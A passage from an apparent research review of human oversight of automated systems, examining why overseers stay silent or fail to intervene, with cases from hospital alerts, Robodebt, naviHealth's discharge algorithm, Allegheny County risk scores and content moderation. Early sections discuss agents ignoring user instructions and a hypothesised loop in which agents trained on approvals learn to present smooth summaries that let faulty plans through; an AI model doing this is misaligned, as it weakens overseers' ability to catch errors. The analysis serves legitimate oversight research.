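These cases show that an ignored instruction can make people intervene more forcefully, but they are poor evidence of how often this happens. Journalists heard about both users because they complained to a large audience. Someone who watched an agent ignore two instructions, then gave up and let it finish, would be unlikely to make the news.

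### Approvals as training data

Careless approvals could also affect what agents learn to do. Developers commonly train language models on human feedback, and they often evaluate deployed agents partly by how users respond. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) describes a possible feedback loop in which a tired or disengaged user approves an action quickly because the agent's explanation reads well. If the developer counts that approval as a success, training will favour outputs that win quick approval, such as confident summaries and simplified plans that are easy to skim. Such outputs make it harder for users to exercise judgement, so later approvals become even less careful.

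Nobody has to intend this. It can happen whenever the thing a developer measures, approval, differs from the thing the developer wants, which is correct work that someone has properly checked. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 10% of an agent's plans are faulty and that it can present them in two ways. Users who read a detailed version catch 80% of the faults, and users who read a smooth summary catch 30%. If they approve everything else, the results are:

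| Presentation | Approved | Faulty plans approved, as a share of all plans |
|---|---|---|
| Detailed version | 92% | 2% |
| Smooth summary | 97% | 7% |

A developer who trains the agent to maximise approval will end up with the smooth summary, even though that summary lets through more than three times as many faulty plans.

This process would make faults harder to spot without directly making interventions less effective. Perceived futility could still reinforce it, since a user who approves a bad plan because objecting seems pointless sends the developer the same signal as one who likes the plan. The developer would also lose rejections that might have led to a better agent, and the lack of improvement could confirm the user's belief that objecting achieves nothing.

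Mitchell and colleagues call the loop "potential" and do not report an experiment that tests it. Each step is plausible, but the loop depends on developers training on approvals without checking how carefully people reviewed the work, and Anthropic's posts describe a high approval rate as a sign that people aren't paying attention. Mitchell and colleagues note that developers are moving towards training models on feedback from other AI systems. They think this makes human feedback less effective at correcting models, but it would also weaken the loop because careless approvals would have less influence on training.

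A developer could test the hypothesis by training one version of an agent on all approvals and another only on approvals that independent reviewers had confirmed. If the loop is real, people should catch fewer planted faults in the first version's work than in the second's when both contain the same number.

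## Alarms, error reports and silence in monitoring jobs

Hospital research can supply the evidence about beliefs that is missing from the records of coding agents. Hospital computers log how doctors and nurses respond to warnings, and researchers have long asked staff why they report hazards or stay silent about them. Most of this research doesn't involve AI, but the staff, like overseers of AI, watch for uncommon dangers and decide whether to act on them.

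### Alerts that clinicians dismiss

Prescribing software can warn a doctor that a drug interacts with another the patient takes, but doctors dismiss most of these warnings. *Using shared clinical decision support to reduce adverse drug events* (2025), a review, gives override rates for interaction alerts of 49% to 96%, with a median of 87%. The range dates back to at least 2006, because *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue* (Ancker, Edwards and colleagues, 2017) takes it from a paper published that year.

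Ancker and colleagues wanted to know why clinicians dismiss so many alerts. Clinicians may be overloaded, getting too many alerts, many of them uninformative, while doing complicated work. Or they may be desensitised, responding less and less to any alert they keep seeing. The researchers analysed almost 1.6 million alerts that 112 primary care clinicians in and around New York received between 2010 and mid-2013.

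The typical clinician accepted 19% of reminders and almost no drug alerts. With each additional reminder per visit, clinicians became 30% less likely to accept each one. They also became 10% less likely to accept a reminder with every five-point rise in the share of repeats (reminders the same clinician had already seen for the same patient that year). Repeats made up 16.5% of reminders for a clinician at the lower quartile and 35.1% for one at the upper quartile. That 18.6-point gap implies an acceptance rate about a third lower for the clinician at the upper quartile (0.9^3.72 = 0.68).

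The number of patients or visits made no difference. Clinicians also didn't generally tire of new reminders. The clinics introduced six during the study, and only the one for flu vaccination showed an early peak followed by a decline. Patients seen late in the season had probably had the vaccine elsewhere.

These are mostly comparisons between clinicians, and those who get more alerts may differ in other ways. Ancker and colleagues also could not judge which overrides were correct.

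Dismissing an alert is an intervention, because the doctor rejects the software's output, and it works every time. An 87% override rate therefore doesn't show that doctors have given up. Futility is a much more plausible explanation for the behavior of the Polish clerks, who changed fewer than 1% of the computer's profiles, than for that of the doctors.

An alert can also prompt someone to intervene, as when a tool flags suspicious AI outputs for an overseer, and ignoring it is then a failure to act. But the evidence suggests that clinicians doubt the alert rather than the usefulness of responding to it. At one hospital in the 2025 review, doctors received an average of 48 alerts per admission, and 92% were clinically insignificant. In the inspection model, these false alarms lower q, whereas futility lowers e, the chance that acting helps.

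Clinicians do respond to alerts they have reason to believe. *Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice* (2025) covers warnings about common painkillers for patients whose genes make them process the drugs slowly. Clinicians overrode 37% of the 2,361 alerts. When the patient had previously had such a drug, they overrode 60%. When the patient had not, they overrode only 37 of 949, or 4%. Changing the prescription would have been equally possible in both cases, but a patient who has already taken the drug without trouble gives the doctor a reason to doubt the warning. (She may also find it harder to take away a painkiller that a patient relies on.)

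Alarms on patient monitors are a more ambiguous case. *Wearable Electronic Monitoring of Vital Signs in Hospitalised Adults* (2026) reviews 48 studies that examined alerts, 30 of which found mainly negative effects. Staff ignored alarms and sometimes switched them off because so many were "false or non-actionable". A non-actionable alarm may be correct but leave the nurse with nothing useful to do, which is closer to futility than a false alarm is. Studies that group the two together can't show how much each contributes to staff ignoring alarms.

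### Reports that get no reply

Hospitals also ask staff to report errors and near misses. These reports are meant to prevent future errors, like a radiologist's report to the developers of a faulty AI tool, and do little for the patient already affected. They therefore depend entirely on somebody else acting, often where the reporter can't see it.

*Policy implementers' perspectives of the implementation of the national guidelines* (2026) describes staff in South African hospitals who said they rarely learned what happened to their reports. A junior doctor said there was little motivation to fill in the forms without knowing "whether they yield any benefit". A nurse saw "no point in me reporting something" without feedback.

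People who hear little about what their reports change can still believe that reporting leads to action. *Barriers to Incident Reporting by Physicians* (2024) surveyed 39 surgeons and urologists, including trainees. Of the 38 who answered a question about feedback, 25 agreed that they heard too little about changes made in response to reports. Yet 28 of the 39 believed that reports led to action, so at least 14 held both views. Twenty-six also felt that a report targets the person rather than the problem, which gave them a reason to fear reporting.

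In other surveys, nurses give missing feedback as one of many reasons for not reporting. In *Patient Safety Culture* (2024), 82% of nurses said they had not reported an incident in the past year. They said the form was long and they had no time to complete it, and some didn't know the reporting system existed. They were also less inclined to report errors that did no serious harm or that someone else had made. *Experiences and Perceptions of Registered Nurses Who Work in Acute Care* (2025), a review, includes a survey of 251 Iranian nurses. About half had experienced an error, and 71% had not reported it. They cited the lack of feedback alongside blame, demotion and financial penalties.

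None of this shows that replying to reports would produce more of them. Staff who rarely report may have had fewer chances to receive feedback. An intervention study would also need to measure whether staff believe that reports achieve nothing. *From blame to learning* (2026) evaluated a programme that trained head nurses in "just culture", which treats errors as something to learn from rather than punish. Its questionnaire on nurses' silence covered fear, poor communication channels and the expectation that nurses should keep quiet. It had no separate category for the belief that reports achieve nothing, so a fall in the total score could not show that this belief had changed.

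Interviews with nurses offer some evidence that feedback encourages people to speak up again. *Patterns and Potential Relationships of Organizational Silence Types Among Clinical Nurses* (Chen, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) combined 19 qualitative reports on why nurses withhold concerns. One early-career nurse was willing to suggest more improvements after her head nurse had accepted one. South Korean nurses said they were more willing to raise later concerns if a manager explained why a problem could not be solved.

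Abramson and colleagues' theory of helplessness suggests why explaining a decision not to act can encourage people to keep speaking up. A nurse who learns that the budget ruled out her proposal knows the specific cause of that failure. If she hears nothing, she may conclude that nobody acts on what nurses say, and so expect every later suggestion to fail as well.

### Silence from futility and silence from fear

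Organisational psychologists call it acquiescent silence when people withhold a concern because they expect that voicing it will change nothing, and quiescent or defensive silence when they withhold it out of fear. Knoll, Götz and colleagues (2021), in *International Differences in Employee Silence Motives*, compare acquiescent silence to learned helplessness because both involve a subdued unhappiness rather than the agitation that comes with fear. They did not test whether the two develop in the same way.

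A questionnaire tested on 8,222 employees in 33 countries distinguishes between motives for staying silent. Respondents recall times when a colleague or supervisor acted in a way they thought wrong, inefficient or otherwise problematic. They then rate how often they stayed silent for each of 12 reasons, from "never" to "very frequently". There are three reasons for each of four motives, which are futility, fear, a wish to protect other people, and self-interest, such as avoiding extra work.

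A model with four separate but related motives for silence fitted the data better than one with a single tendency to stay silent. Employees in societies that accept large differences in power reported more silence from futility (acquiescent silence), but not significantly more silence from fear.

Survey wording does not always separate futility from fear. *Silence Among First-Line Managers in Eldercare and Their Continuous Improvement Work*, a Swedish study, measured futility with the statements "nothing would have changed anyway" and "no one would have listened anyway". It measured fear with "fear of negative consequences" and bad experiences of speaking up in the past. Someone whose past concerns had all gone unanswered could reasonably tick the statement about bad experiences and be counted as afraid.

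The two motives can also come from a single event. Chen and colleagues describe nurses who objected to unfair scheduling. Managers ignored the objections and treated the nurses as troublemakers. Anyone watching could learn both that objecting doesn't work and that it is risky. Chen and colleagues stress that such accounts don't show one kind of silence turning into the other.

Futility is sometimes a more common reason for silence than fear. Creese, Byrne and colleagues surveyed hospital doctors in Ireland for *I feel I have no voice* (2021), and 227 said they would not raise concerns about their working conditions. Of the 200 who explained why, 140 gave reasons the researchers classed as apathy, mainly that nothing would change, and 78 gave reasons of fear; 18 gave both. One intern compared complaining about a lack of resources to "raising my concern about global warming".

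The apathy category is broader than futility, because it includes doctors who said they had no time or energy to push for change. Many of the silent doctors also said they would speak up about a patient's care. One saw no point in raising concerns about working conditions because nothing would change, but would raise a clinical concern immediately and had done so before. The same doctor also worried that the consultants who receive complaints write references. So a person who is resigned about one subject may still speak up about another, and resignation and fear can occur together.

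Surveys of nurses differ on the strongest motive for silence. In *Exploring the nexus between organizational silence and hospital magnetism* (2026), acquiescent silence, which comes from resignation, scored highest among 390 Chinese nurses. In *The Mediating Role of Organizational Silence* (2026), another Chinese study, the strongest motive was protecting colleagues and the harmony of the ward. *Speaking up about patient safety in psychiatric hospitals* (2019) found little resignation among staff. Because these findings vary, an organisation that wants to know why its own overseers are quiet will have to ask them.

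### Speaking up and holding back

Sherf, Parke and Isaakyan (2021), in *Distinguishing Voice and Silence at Work*, found that speaking up and staying silent are only weakly related, with a correlation of −0.15 across earlier studies, so whatever increases one doesn't necessarily reduce the other. On any single issue, a person either speaks or doesn't, but over several months someone may raise many concerns and suppress many others, or may have few concerns to raise or suppress.

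Sherf and colleagues compared two beliefs that might explain these behaviours. Perceived impact is the belief that speaking up can change something, which makes it roughly the opposite of perceived futility. Psychological safety is the belief that one can take such a risk without being punished or humiliated. Psych Safety's *Distinguishing Voice and Silence at Work*, a summary of the research, gives the share of the explained differences between people that each belief accounted for:

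| Behaviour | Perceived impact | Psychological safety |
|---|---|---|
| Speaking up | 67% | 28% |
| Staying silent | 11% | 85% |

These are shares of the variation the analysis explained, which may be a small part of the total. For example, if the analysis explained 20% of the variation in how often people speak up, perceived impact would account for about 13 of those 20 percentage points.

The analysis covered 162 papers. Sherf and colleagues found the same pattern when they followed employees for six months. Speaking up and silence did not predict later changes in the two beliefs, which makes it less likely that the behaviour produces the belief. A third factor, such as a new manager who listens, could still affect both belief and behaviour. Chen and colleagues cite a survey by Lee and colleagues that found a similar pattern among nurses, although it did not ask about their motives for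 silence.

The 11% figure is surprisingly low if many people keep quiet because they think speaking up is futile, as the Irish doctors did. Part of the explanation may be statistical, since a belief that nearly everyone in a workplace shares can keep them all quiet but can't explain why some are quieter than others.

Alternatively, an overseer who doubts that intervening works may already have stopped looking for faults, as the model of inspection predicts. She then has no concerns to withhold, so she can truthfully say that she has never held one back, and only the small number of faults she reports would suggest a problem. If so, a survey that asks overseers about suppressed concerns would detect fear much better than a sense of futility.

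*Associations between burnout, employee silence and voice*, a meta-analysis of 84 studies with 34,975 participants, found that people with more burnout stay silent more and speak up less (a correlation of 0.36). Burnout could leave people without the energy to raise a concern, or months of holding back could wear them down. A tired nurse might also say that speaking up would change nothing when she mostly lacks the energy to try.

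### Nurses who work under AI scores

In early 2024 National Nurses United, the largest US union of registered nurses, surveyed its members about AI at work, and more than 2,300 replied. About half said their employer used software to estimate how ill each patient was and how many hours of nursing the patient would need. Of these nurses, 69% said the software's estimate did not match their own assessment.

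Many nurses also said they could not correct such systems. Where software assessed conditions such as wounds or pain from images and sound, 29% of nurses said they could not change the assessments. Where it predicted a patient's outcome, risk of complications or readiness for discharge, 40% said they could not change the score.

These nurses cannot change the score, which is enough to explain why they don't, whether or not they believe intervening is futile. They may still be able to help the patient by checking on him more often or calling a doctor. But if the hospital bases staffing on the score and the score is too low, a nurse who knows it is wrong will have less time to do either.

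The union's announcement includes no figures on how often nurses who can change the score do so, or whether it helps. A nurse might raise a patient's score and still get no extra colleague on the shift, in which case her correction would change only the record. The announcement also doesn't show whether nurses who cannot change the scores have stopped checking them. The many who reported a mismatch were evidently still comparing the computer's estimate with the patient's condition, at least some of the time.

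The union also had a stake in the results, which it published with a call for an immediate pause on introducing AI in health care. Tech Policy Press' *The Nurses Union Breaking Ranks to Fight AI in Hospitals* describes its broader campaign. Members with complaints may have been more likely to answer. "Unable to modify" could also mean that the screen had no edit button, that a manager forbade changes, or that nobody had shown the nurse how to make them.

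### How far to trust a stated reason

Asking people is the most direct way to learn whether they think speaking up is futile. But their answers don't show whether they are right, and are weak evidence that this belief kept them silent. Someone who kept quiet because she was busy may decide afterwards that speaking up would have been useless.

Futility is also a comfortable reason to give, because it places the fault with the organisation. Admitting fear can be embarrassing or feel risky, and admitting neglect means confessing to not doing the job. Some people who write "nothing would change" may therefore have had another reason. In the Irish survey, if just 32 of the doctors who mentioned only futility had really been afraid, fear would have been the more common reason, by 110 to 108. The survey did not prevent doctors from admitting fear, since 78 did, but it does not show how many others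 preferred to leave it out.

Researchers could estimate this by randomly assigning staff to give their reasons either anonymously or under their names. If the anonymous group cites fear and neglect more often than the named group, and futility less often, some people have been citing futility to hide the other two reasons.

The earlier test of restoring efficacy in part of the work could also check whether people's stated reasons predict their later behaviour. A hospital would first ask staff why they had not reported incidents. Then, in a random half of its wards, it would act on every report and tell the reporter what had changed. If the stated reasons were accurate, staff in those wards who had said "nothing would have changed" should start reporting, while those who had said they were afraid should change much less. If both groups responded equally, their stated reasons would be a poor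 guide to why they had not reported.

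## Cases in which staff objected to automated decisions

The reasons people give for staying silent are hard to check, but staff who object often leave a record in emails, internal messages or logs of overridden scores. These can show what staff saw, whom they told and whether the decision changed.

The public knows about two of the cases below, Australia's Robodebt scheme and the US company naviHealth, because one led to a public inquiry and the other to a lawsuit. Problems that a manager fixes after the first complaint rarely lead to either, so these two cases show how objections can fail, but not how often they do. In the remaining case, a child-welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, staff regularly overruled the computer.

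### Robodebt

Robodebt was an Australian government scheme for reclaiming welfare payments. It ran from July 2015 to November 2019 in four successive versions, according to *Part A* of the Australian Public Service Commission's report on the officials involved. The scheme took a person's annual pay from tax records, spread it evenly over the year, and compared the result with the income they had reported while on benefits.

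This method, called income averaging, is inaccurate for anyone whose pay varies. Suppose a woman is out of work for 13 fortnights and correctly reports no income, then earns $2,000 a fortnight for the other 13. Her annual pay is $26,000, or $1,000 a fortnight on average. The scheme would treat her as having earned $1,000 in each fortnight she was out of work, and would bill her for benefits she was entitled to. She would then have to prove that she didn't owe the money. The New Daily (2023) reported that the government wrongly recovered more than $750 million from 381,000 people, which is about $2,000 each.

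Robodebt did not involve machine learning. A compliance officer with the right payslips could check an averaged figure by hand and be certain it was wrong, whereas overseers of an AI system can seldom be so sure. The case is therefore a fairly good guide to what happens after people spot an AI's mistake, though a poor one to how well they spot mistakes.

In early 2016, Colleen Taylor, a compliance officer in Queensland, wrote to her supervisor and an internal help desk that managers were telling staff to ignore evidence that no debt existed. The Mandarin's *Frank and fearless advice in the robodebt royal commission final report* quotes her as writing, "We are being asked to commit a fraudulent act."

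Her warnings went unheeded, and she retired in mid-2017, according to The Canberra Times. More powerful people had no more success. The Mandarin reports that while the scheme was still a proposal, an official named Kimber drafted an email warning that existing policy and legislation did not support it, but the wording was softened before the email went any further. In December 2016 the tax office wrote to the department about its use of tax data. The scheme still continued for almost three more years, so another email from Queensland was unlikely to stop it.

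Other frontline staff later told the Royal Commission, the public inquiry into the scheme, that they and their bosses had known the debt recovery was illegal. *More Robodebt frontline staff accounts posted ahead of Royal Commission's final report* (Johnson, 2023) describes these anonymous submissions, which suggest that objecting can be futile for reasons unrelated to lost forms or overnight imports. Reporting a fault usually works by telling someone about a problem they didn't know about. If the manager already knows and has decided to carry on, even a well-written report can't work that way.

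People wrote these submissions after the scheme had become a national scandal, so some may remember being more certain than they were. Taylor's messages are better evidence because she wrote them in 2016, before anyone knew how the scheme would end.

Taylor objected, left, and testified to the Royal Commission in December 2022. When an organisation loses its most persistent objector, its staff may appear to have stopped objecting. Suppose that nine officers in a team of ten each dispute 2% of the debts they handle and the tenth disputes 20%. The team disputes 3.8% overall. If the tenth retires and her replacement behaves like the others, the rate drops to 2%. A manager could read the drop as a sign of discouragement or as proof that the scheme had improved, even though the remaining officers dispute debts as often as before.

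The official response focused on more senior people. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) made 57 recommendations and referred individuals to other bodies. The Australian Public Service Commission, which ran inquiries into officials' conduct, blamed a fairly small number of public servants for "lacking courage and curiosity to challenge assumptions". The Canberra Times reported that the anti-corruption commission at first declined to investigate the six people referred to it, and that this worried Taylor, who had by then received a medal for raising the alarm. The commission later took up the referrals, which concerned the process leading to Cabinet approval, the dealings with outside reviewers in 2017, and legal doubts raised in 2018 (National Anti-Corruption Commission, 2026), but not the handling of frontline warnings.

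The scheme might well have ended earlier if senior officials had shown more courage. Taylor already had plenty of courage, but she needed someone with the power to stop a debt notice and a duty to answer her.

### naviHealth's discharge dates

Many older Americans have Medicare Advantage, private insurance that the government funds. When such a patient goes from a hospital to a nursing home for rehabilitation, the insurer decides how long to pay. Several large insurers gave this work to naviHealth, which UnitedHealth Group, the largest of them, bought in 2020. An algorithm called nH Predict compared each patient with 6 million earlier patients in a database and estimated how long the patient would need to stay.

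The central dispute is whether nH Predict also decided when payment stopped. The company has always maintained that the tool is only a guide and that medical directors make the decisions using Medicare's rules. But Ross and Herman (2023), drawing on internal documents and interviews with former employees, found that naviHealth told its care coordinators, also called case managers, to time their reviews so that patients could leave on the exact date the algorithm had projected. *Finalist*, a Pulitzer Prize page, reproduces their investigation for the health news site STAT.

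Case managers were well placed to see when that date was wrong. They collected the medical records, ran the algorithm and spoke with patients, and the ones Ross and Herman interviewed for their last article were all licensed therapists. They could tell when a patient still needed intravenous antibiotics or could not climb the stairs at home. But staff did not always find out what happened to patients after discharge, so they could recognise a bad prediction without learning how much harm an objection might have prevented.

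Case managers objected by recommending a longer stay, which one of the company's physicians then accepted or rejected. In 2021, staff in at least two states noticed that physicians were cutting off seriously ill patients whom staff had clearly marked as not ready to leave. One employee had written twice about a patient on a drip, but the physician still refused a longer stay. When staff complained about one physician, a supervisor replied that the physician "isn't necessarily reading and looking at everything we're doing". The supervisor added that they should keep documenting their cases and that some poor decisions were inevitable with so many complicated patients.

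It is hard to think of a reply more likely to make people feel that objecting is futile. If the physician does not read the notes, a careful case manager has no more influence than a careless one. One inattentive physician would be a specific cause, in the terms of Abramson and colleagues, and staff could still expect better luck with others. By calling bad decisions inevitable, the supervisor turned it into a cause that would last and would apply to everyone. (A senior manager told Ross and Herman that the company had not known of these complaints, and that it trained its physicians to read every document.)

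In 2022 the company expected case managers to keep their patients' total days in nursing homes within 3% of the algorithm's projection. In 2023 it tightened this target to less than 1%. For ten patients projected to stay 100 days in total, that left a margin of less than one day.

A single justified extension could use up that allowance many times over. LeadingAge, a group representing nursing homes, described a patient whom the algorithm expected to leave after about 13 days but whose prescription for drip medicine ran for another 16. Under the 1% target, 16 extra days are the allowance on

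16 / 0.01 = 1,600 predicted days

The reporters watched one case manager receive an estimate of 17 days for a man with a broken shoulder. At 17 days each, 1,600 days is about 94 patients, and that case manager had 27. Under the earlier 3% target, the equivalent number would have been about 31 patients. The target applied to total days, so patients who left early would offset some of the extra days, but a case manager with two or three very sick patients could still miss it without making a bad judgement.

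The company told Ross and Herman that the target was one of several measures, that it did not apply to any individual patient's care, and that supervisors would not judge anyone on it alone. But former case managers recalled that their supervisors cared about little besides the target.

Staff said that when they "dared to ask for extensions at all", as the reporters put it, most of their requests for longer stays failed. Amber Lynch, an occupational therapist, began telling angry families that she was only a messenger. The company fired her in 2023 for missing performance goals, including the length-of-stay target, and for filing documents late, which she blamed on her caseload. Others kept doing the job, including one who had learned to distrust the estimates on sight.

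This evidence comes from a handful of former employees, most of them anonymous because they feared retaliation. People who left unhappily are also more likely to talk to reporters. But several of these former employees thought the algorithm was useful and objected only to how managers applied it. The internal messages date from 2021, before the lawsuit and the publicity, which makes them harder to dismiss as hindsight.

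### Appeals and the lawsuit

Patients could appeal denials, and their appeals seem to have worked much better than staff objections. Potter (2026), in *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn’t New. Here’s Where It Actually Stands*, explains that the often-quoted "90% error rate" of nH Predict comes from the lawsuit, which alleges that about 90% of appealed denials were overturned. According to the same complaint, only about 0.2% of patients appealed. Those who did probably had unusually strong cases, so the figure can't be an error rate for all denials.

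A case manager who could not win an extension might therefore have achieved more by encouraging the family to appeal. But an appeal typically kept the patient in the nursing home for several more days, and managers wanted to know why, so encouraging one drew attention to the case manager.

Winning an appeal did not always settle the matter either, because it overturned only one denial and did not prevent another. Gloria Bent, whose husband was recovering from brain surgery, had two denials overturned. A third arrived a few days after the second victory, and this time she lost. Her husband went home with a fever and was back in hospital the next day with what turned out to be meningitis.

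Patients' families sued in November 2023. Judge John Tunheim dismissed most of their claims but allowed two to proceed, for breach of contract and of the duty of good faith. UnitedHealthcare's plan documents had stated that clinical staff and physicians would make the decisions, so the question became whether an algorithm had made them instead. The US District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (March 2026) required the company to produce documents on how it had evaluated, paid and disciplined its care coordinators since November 2017. It deferred the question of whether nH Predict made coverage decisions.

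UnitedHealth Group again denies the central allegations in its *Second Amended Answer to First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2026), filed on September 4. Under the May timetable in Elkins's *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (2026), the plaintiffs have until December 31, 2026 to ask for permission to represent all affected patients, and the case is expected to be ready for trial around December 6, 2027. Those dates may slip, because at a hearing on September 1 the court extended one of the plaintiffs' deadlines and asked both sides to propose changes to the rest (US District Court for the District of Minnesota, *Minute Entry*, 2026).

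### Risk scores in Allegheny County

When someone reports possible child abuse or neglect to the Allegheny County hotline, a call worker decides whether to send an investigator. Since August 2016, the worker has also seen a risk score from 1 to 20. Two statistical models, trained on past referrals, estimate how likely each child is to be removed from home or to be the subject of another call, and the tool displays the highest score for any child in the case. If the score for removal is 18 or more, the screen labels the case a "mandatory screen-in". Despite this label, the worker can still decide against an investigation if a supervisor agrees.

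Some time after the launch, the county discovered and disclosed a fault that had been feeding the models wrong data. Some database queries returned zeros where a family had a history, so the displayed scores were sometimes too low or too high. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) used the fault to test whether workers followed wrong scores as readily as right ones. They recalculated what each score should have been and compared it with the worker's decision. Their data covered 11,802 referrals from January 2015 to December 2017, excluding calls that the law required the county to investigate.

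Besides the score, workers had what the caller told them and the family's records, which they could look up in the same administrative system that supplied data to the models. The correct information was still available there. The tool did not explain its scores, so workers could not see which inputs were wrong.

County workers and supervisors objected by making a different decision, which took effect. They declined to investigate 34% of the cases labelled mandatory, and 43% of those labelled mandatory by mistake. They also caught scores that were too low. Among cases with a displayed score between 11 and 15, they sent an investigator to almost 60% of those whose score should have been higher, compared with around 30% of the others. After visiting, investigators opened a case for more than half of the first group and 15% of the second.

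Workers could have produced these results without noticing that a score was wrong. Someone who relied mostly on the call and the family's records would often have agreed with the correct score, because it was based on the same records. But workers did take some account of the tool. The county investigated 58% of the cases that would have qualified for the mandatory label before the tool was introduced, and 71% of qualifying cases afterwards.

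De-Arteaga and colleagues describe that increase as sharp and persistent, starting in the month the tool arrived. If workers had gradually learned that overriding was futile, the rate should have kept climbing towards 100% as more of them gave in. But in the 17 months of data after the launch, a third of mandatory labels still did not lead to an investigation. By contrast, clerks in the Polish job centres changed the computer's answer less than 1% of the time.

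The records contain the final decision but not workers' requests to override the tool. If a worker asked to override a mandatory label and the supervisor refused, the case would count as one where the worker had followed the tool, so the 34% includes only overrides that succeeded. Supervisors may have approved nearly every request or refused half of them, and intervention would be much less effective in the second case. The records also don't show whether workers felt pressure to agree with the score.

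De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest that experience helped, since these workers had made the same decisions for years without a score. They do not know whether people hired after 2016 would do as well. Somebody who had never worked without the score might find it harder to see when it was wrong, which would reduce overrides without anyone feeling that they were futile. (Whether human overrides improve decisions in general is a separate question, and the answer is less encouraging.)

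### Futility and fear in the same job

Taylor's problem looks mostly like futility rather than fear, because she put her accusation in writing to her own supervisor, which frightened people rarely do. At naviHealth, futility and fear were mixed. Staff had reason to think that asking would not work, because requests were refused, and that it would be held against them, because managers questioned whether repeat objectors needed retraining.

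The earlier model of an overseer shows why this combination is much worse than either part alone. The table gives the average gain, in minutes, from acting on a fault she has already seen. It uses the same figures as before: a missed fault loses 500 minutes, intervening takes 20, and fear of a reprimand adds 300 to the 20.

| | Every intervention works | 40% of interventions work |
|---|---|---|
| No fear of a reprimand | 480 | 180 |
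| Fear of a reprimand | 180 | −120 |

An overseer has more to lose than to gain by intervening only when she both thinks it is futile and fears the consequences. In that case, she should let the fault through. This could explain why an experienced therapist would see that a patient is plainly not ready to leave and still not ask for an extension.

It also matters what the organisation punishes. A manager who questions everyone who asks for an extension imposes the cost whether or not the request succeeds. A length-of-stay target imposes it only when the patient actually stays longer. If the 300 minutes apply only to successful requests, the gain at 40% efficacy is

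0.4 × (500 − 300) − 20 = 60

which is small but still positive. On these numbers, naviHealth's staff would have had more reason to keep asking if their managers had kept the target and stopped questioning people about requests.

Taylor seems to have objected because she was being made to take part in something she considered fraud, a reason the model leaves out. Refusing to take part can matter to a person even if the debt notice goes out anyway, so a fall in efficacy would not make it pointless. Some overseers may keep objecting for this reason until they leave, long after they have stopped expecting results.

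Case managers at naviHealth whose recommendations went to the physician who reportedly did not read the notes had the same targets and risk of discipline as their colleagues, but less chance of success. If the company assigned cases to physicians more or less at random, a researcher could help separate the effects of futility and fear by comparing how many extensions the two groups requested over the following months for equally ill patients. Fewer requests from the first group would be evidence of futility, because fear should have affected both groups alike.

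## Content moderation by paid staff and volunteers

A content moderator on a social media platform may judge a thousand posts in a day and seldom hears about any of them again, whereas a case manager at naviHealth had a few dozen patients at a time. It is easier to see whether failure drives moderators away when they are volunteers, who can stop whenever they like, than when they are employees who need the wage. X, formerly Twitter, releases data on every note its volunteers have written to correct a post, including the roughly 90% that ordinary users never see.

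### Where a decision can come to nothing

Software does most of the sorting of posts. Algorithms categorise them, deal with some automatically and pass unclear or sensitive ones to people, as Stenzel, Mosene and Efferenn explain in *Inside content moderation*. Barnoy (2026), in *Hybrid Moderation in Practice*, describes one such system, in which the software acts alone when its confidence passes a set threshold, while people decide the uncertain cases and can overrule the software.

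Moderators can only overrule what they see. In January 2025 Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, narrowed its automated detection to severe violations, such as those involving terrorism and drugs. Moderators would review milder violations only if a user reported them, according to Platformer's *Meta surrenders to the right on speech*.

A moderator's decision can also come too late. In the comment sections Barnoy studied, the software either published a comment before a moderator reviewed it or held it for review. If the comment has already been published, blocking it protects only the readers who haven't seen it yet.

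Other people can undo a decision too. A quality analyst may reverse it, or an executive may change the rule behind it. Election Law Blog quotes a BuzzFeed report in which former Facebook policy staff describe how Mark Zuckerberg disliked the punishment they had settled on for the conspiracy theorist Alex Jones, and changed the rules. One called this "somewhat demoralizing" and asked what all the work had been for. (A company spokesman said Zuckerberg had wanted a more nuanced policy.)

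### Nineteen seconds a post

Chatterjee, Gupta and Thomas interviewed 16 paid moderators in India for *To let content be or not be* (*New Media & Society*, 2025). The moderators typically had about 1,500 items to review in an eight-hour shift, with 15 to 20 seconds for each, according to the University of Queensland's *Judgement call* (2025).

They also had to be at least 95% accurate. The Psychologist's *Invisible workers, hidden dangers* explains that "accurate" in this industry means agreeing with a manager or another assessor. A moderator is therefore marked down for a correct decision if the assessor gets it wrong.

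The researchers watched some of the work by screen-share. Their account, *Hard labour conditions of online moderators directly affect how well the internet is policed* (2025), describes a moderator whose software needed four steps to make a post less visible but only two to remove it. To save time, she skipped the posts flagged for reduced visibility, and these often stayed up until another moderator dealt with them. The University of Queensland reports that moderators on some platforms took the opposite shortcut and removed such posts.

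A moderator could take either shortcut without believing that intervening is useless. In the earlier model of an overseer, two extra steps increase the time it takes to intervene (a) but do not change its efficacy (e). The model also assumes that the overseer cares about the harm she averts, but these moderators had to care about their targets. A message to one work group said to anyone who could not meet them, "you may leave".

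Conditions in London were similar. In *Unveiling*, Gebrekidan (2026) interviewed 11 current and former TikTok workers for a project supported by a trade union branch. Their target had risen to 172 videos an hour, or about 21 seconds each. They had to watch every video to the end, mostly at double speed, so anything longer than about 42 seconds put them behind. Workers in Colombia and Kenya reported having only 7 to 12 seconds per case, according to Altiorem's *The hidden human cost of content moderation and data labelling*.

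Fear of losing their jobs obviously influences moderators too, because companies can easily send the work elsewhere. Mark Graham, who directs the labour research unit Fairwork, told the Bureau of Investigative Journalism (2025) that this creates a "race to the bottom" on pay and conditions. By August 2025, TikTok had announced that it might cut 500 jobs in its London moderation department.

Fear seems to have made TikTok moderators object more, though only about their own scores, whereas at naviHealth it discouraged people from objecting. A moderator whom Gebrekidan calls Julius said that anyone who scored below 90% at least three times in a row could lose their job through a "performance improvement plan". Moderators often disputed the decisions that put them on such a plan to defend their jobs, regardless of what happened to the video. Julius considered these disputes "everyone's waste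 of time".

### Moderators who saw no result

Some moderators describe futility more directly. *A Big Tech Accountability in Content Moderation with Feminist Perspective* describes an animal rights activist who repeatedly had to watch a video of teenagers torturing an animal. Facebook's rules did not let him take it down. His superiors consoled him that leaving it up might prompt the police to find the culprits, but that never happened. He appears to be Speagle, a moderator who wept as he described teenagers smashing an iguana against a street, according to reporting by The Verge quoted in Creative Loafing Tampa Bay.

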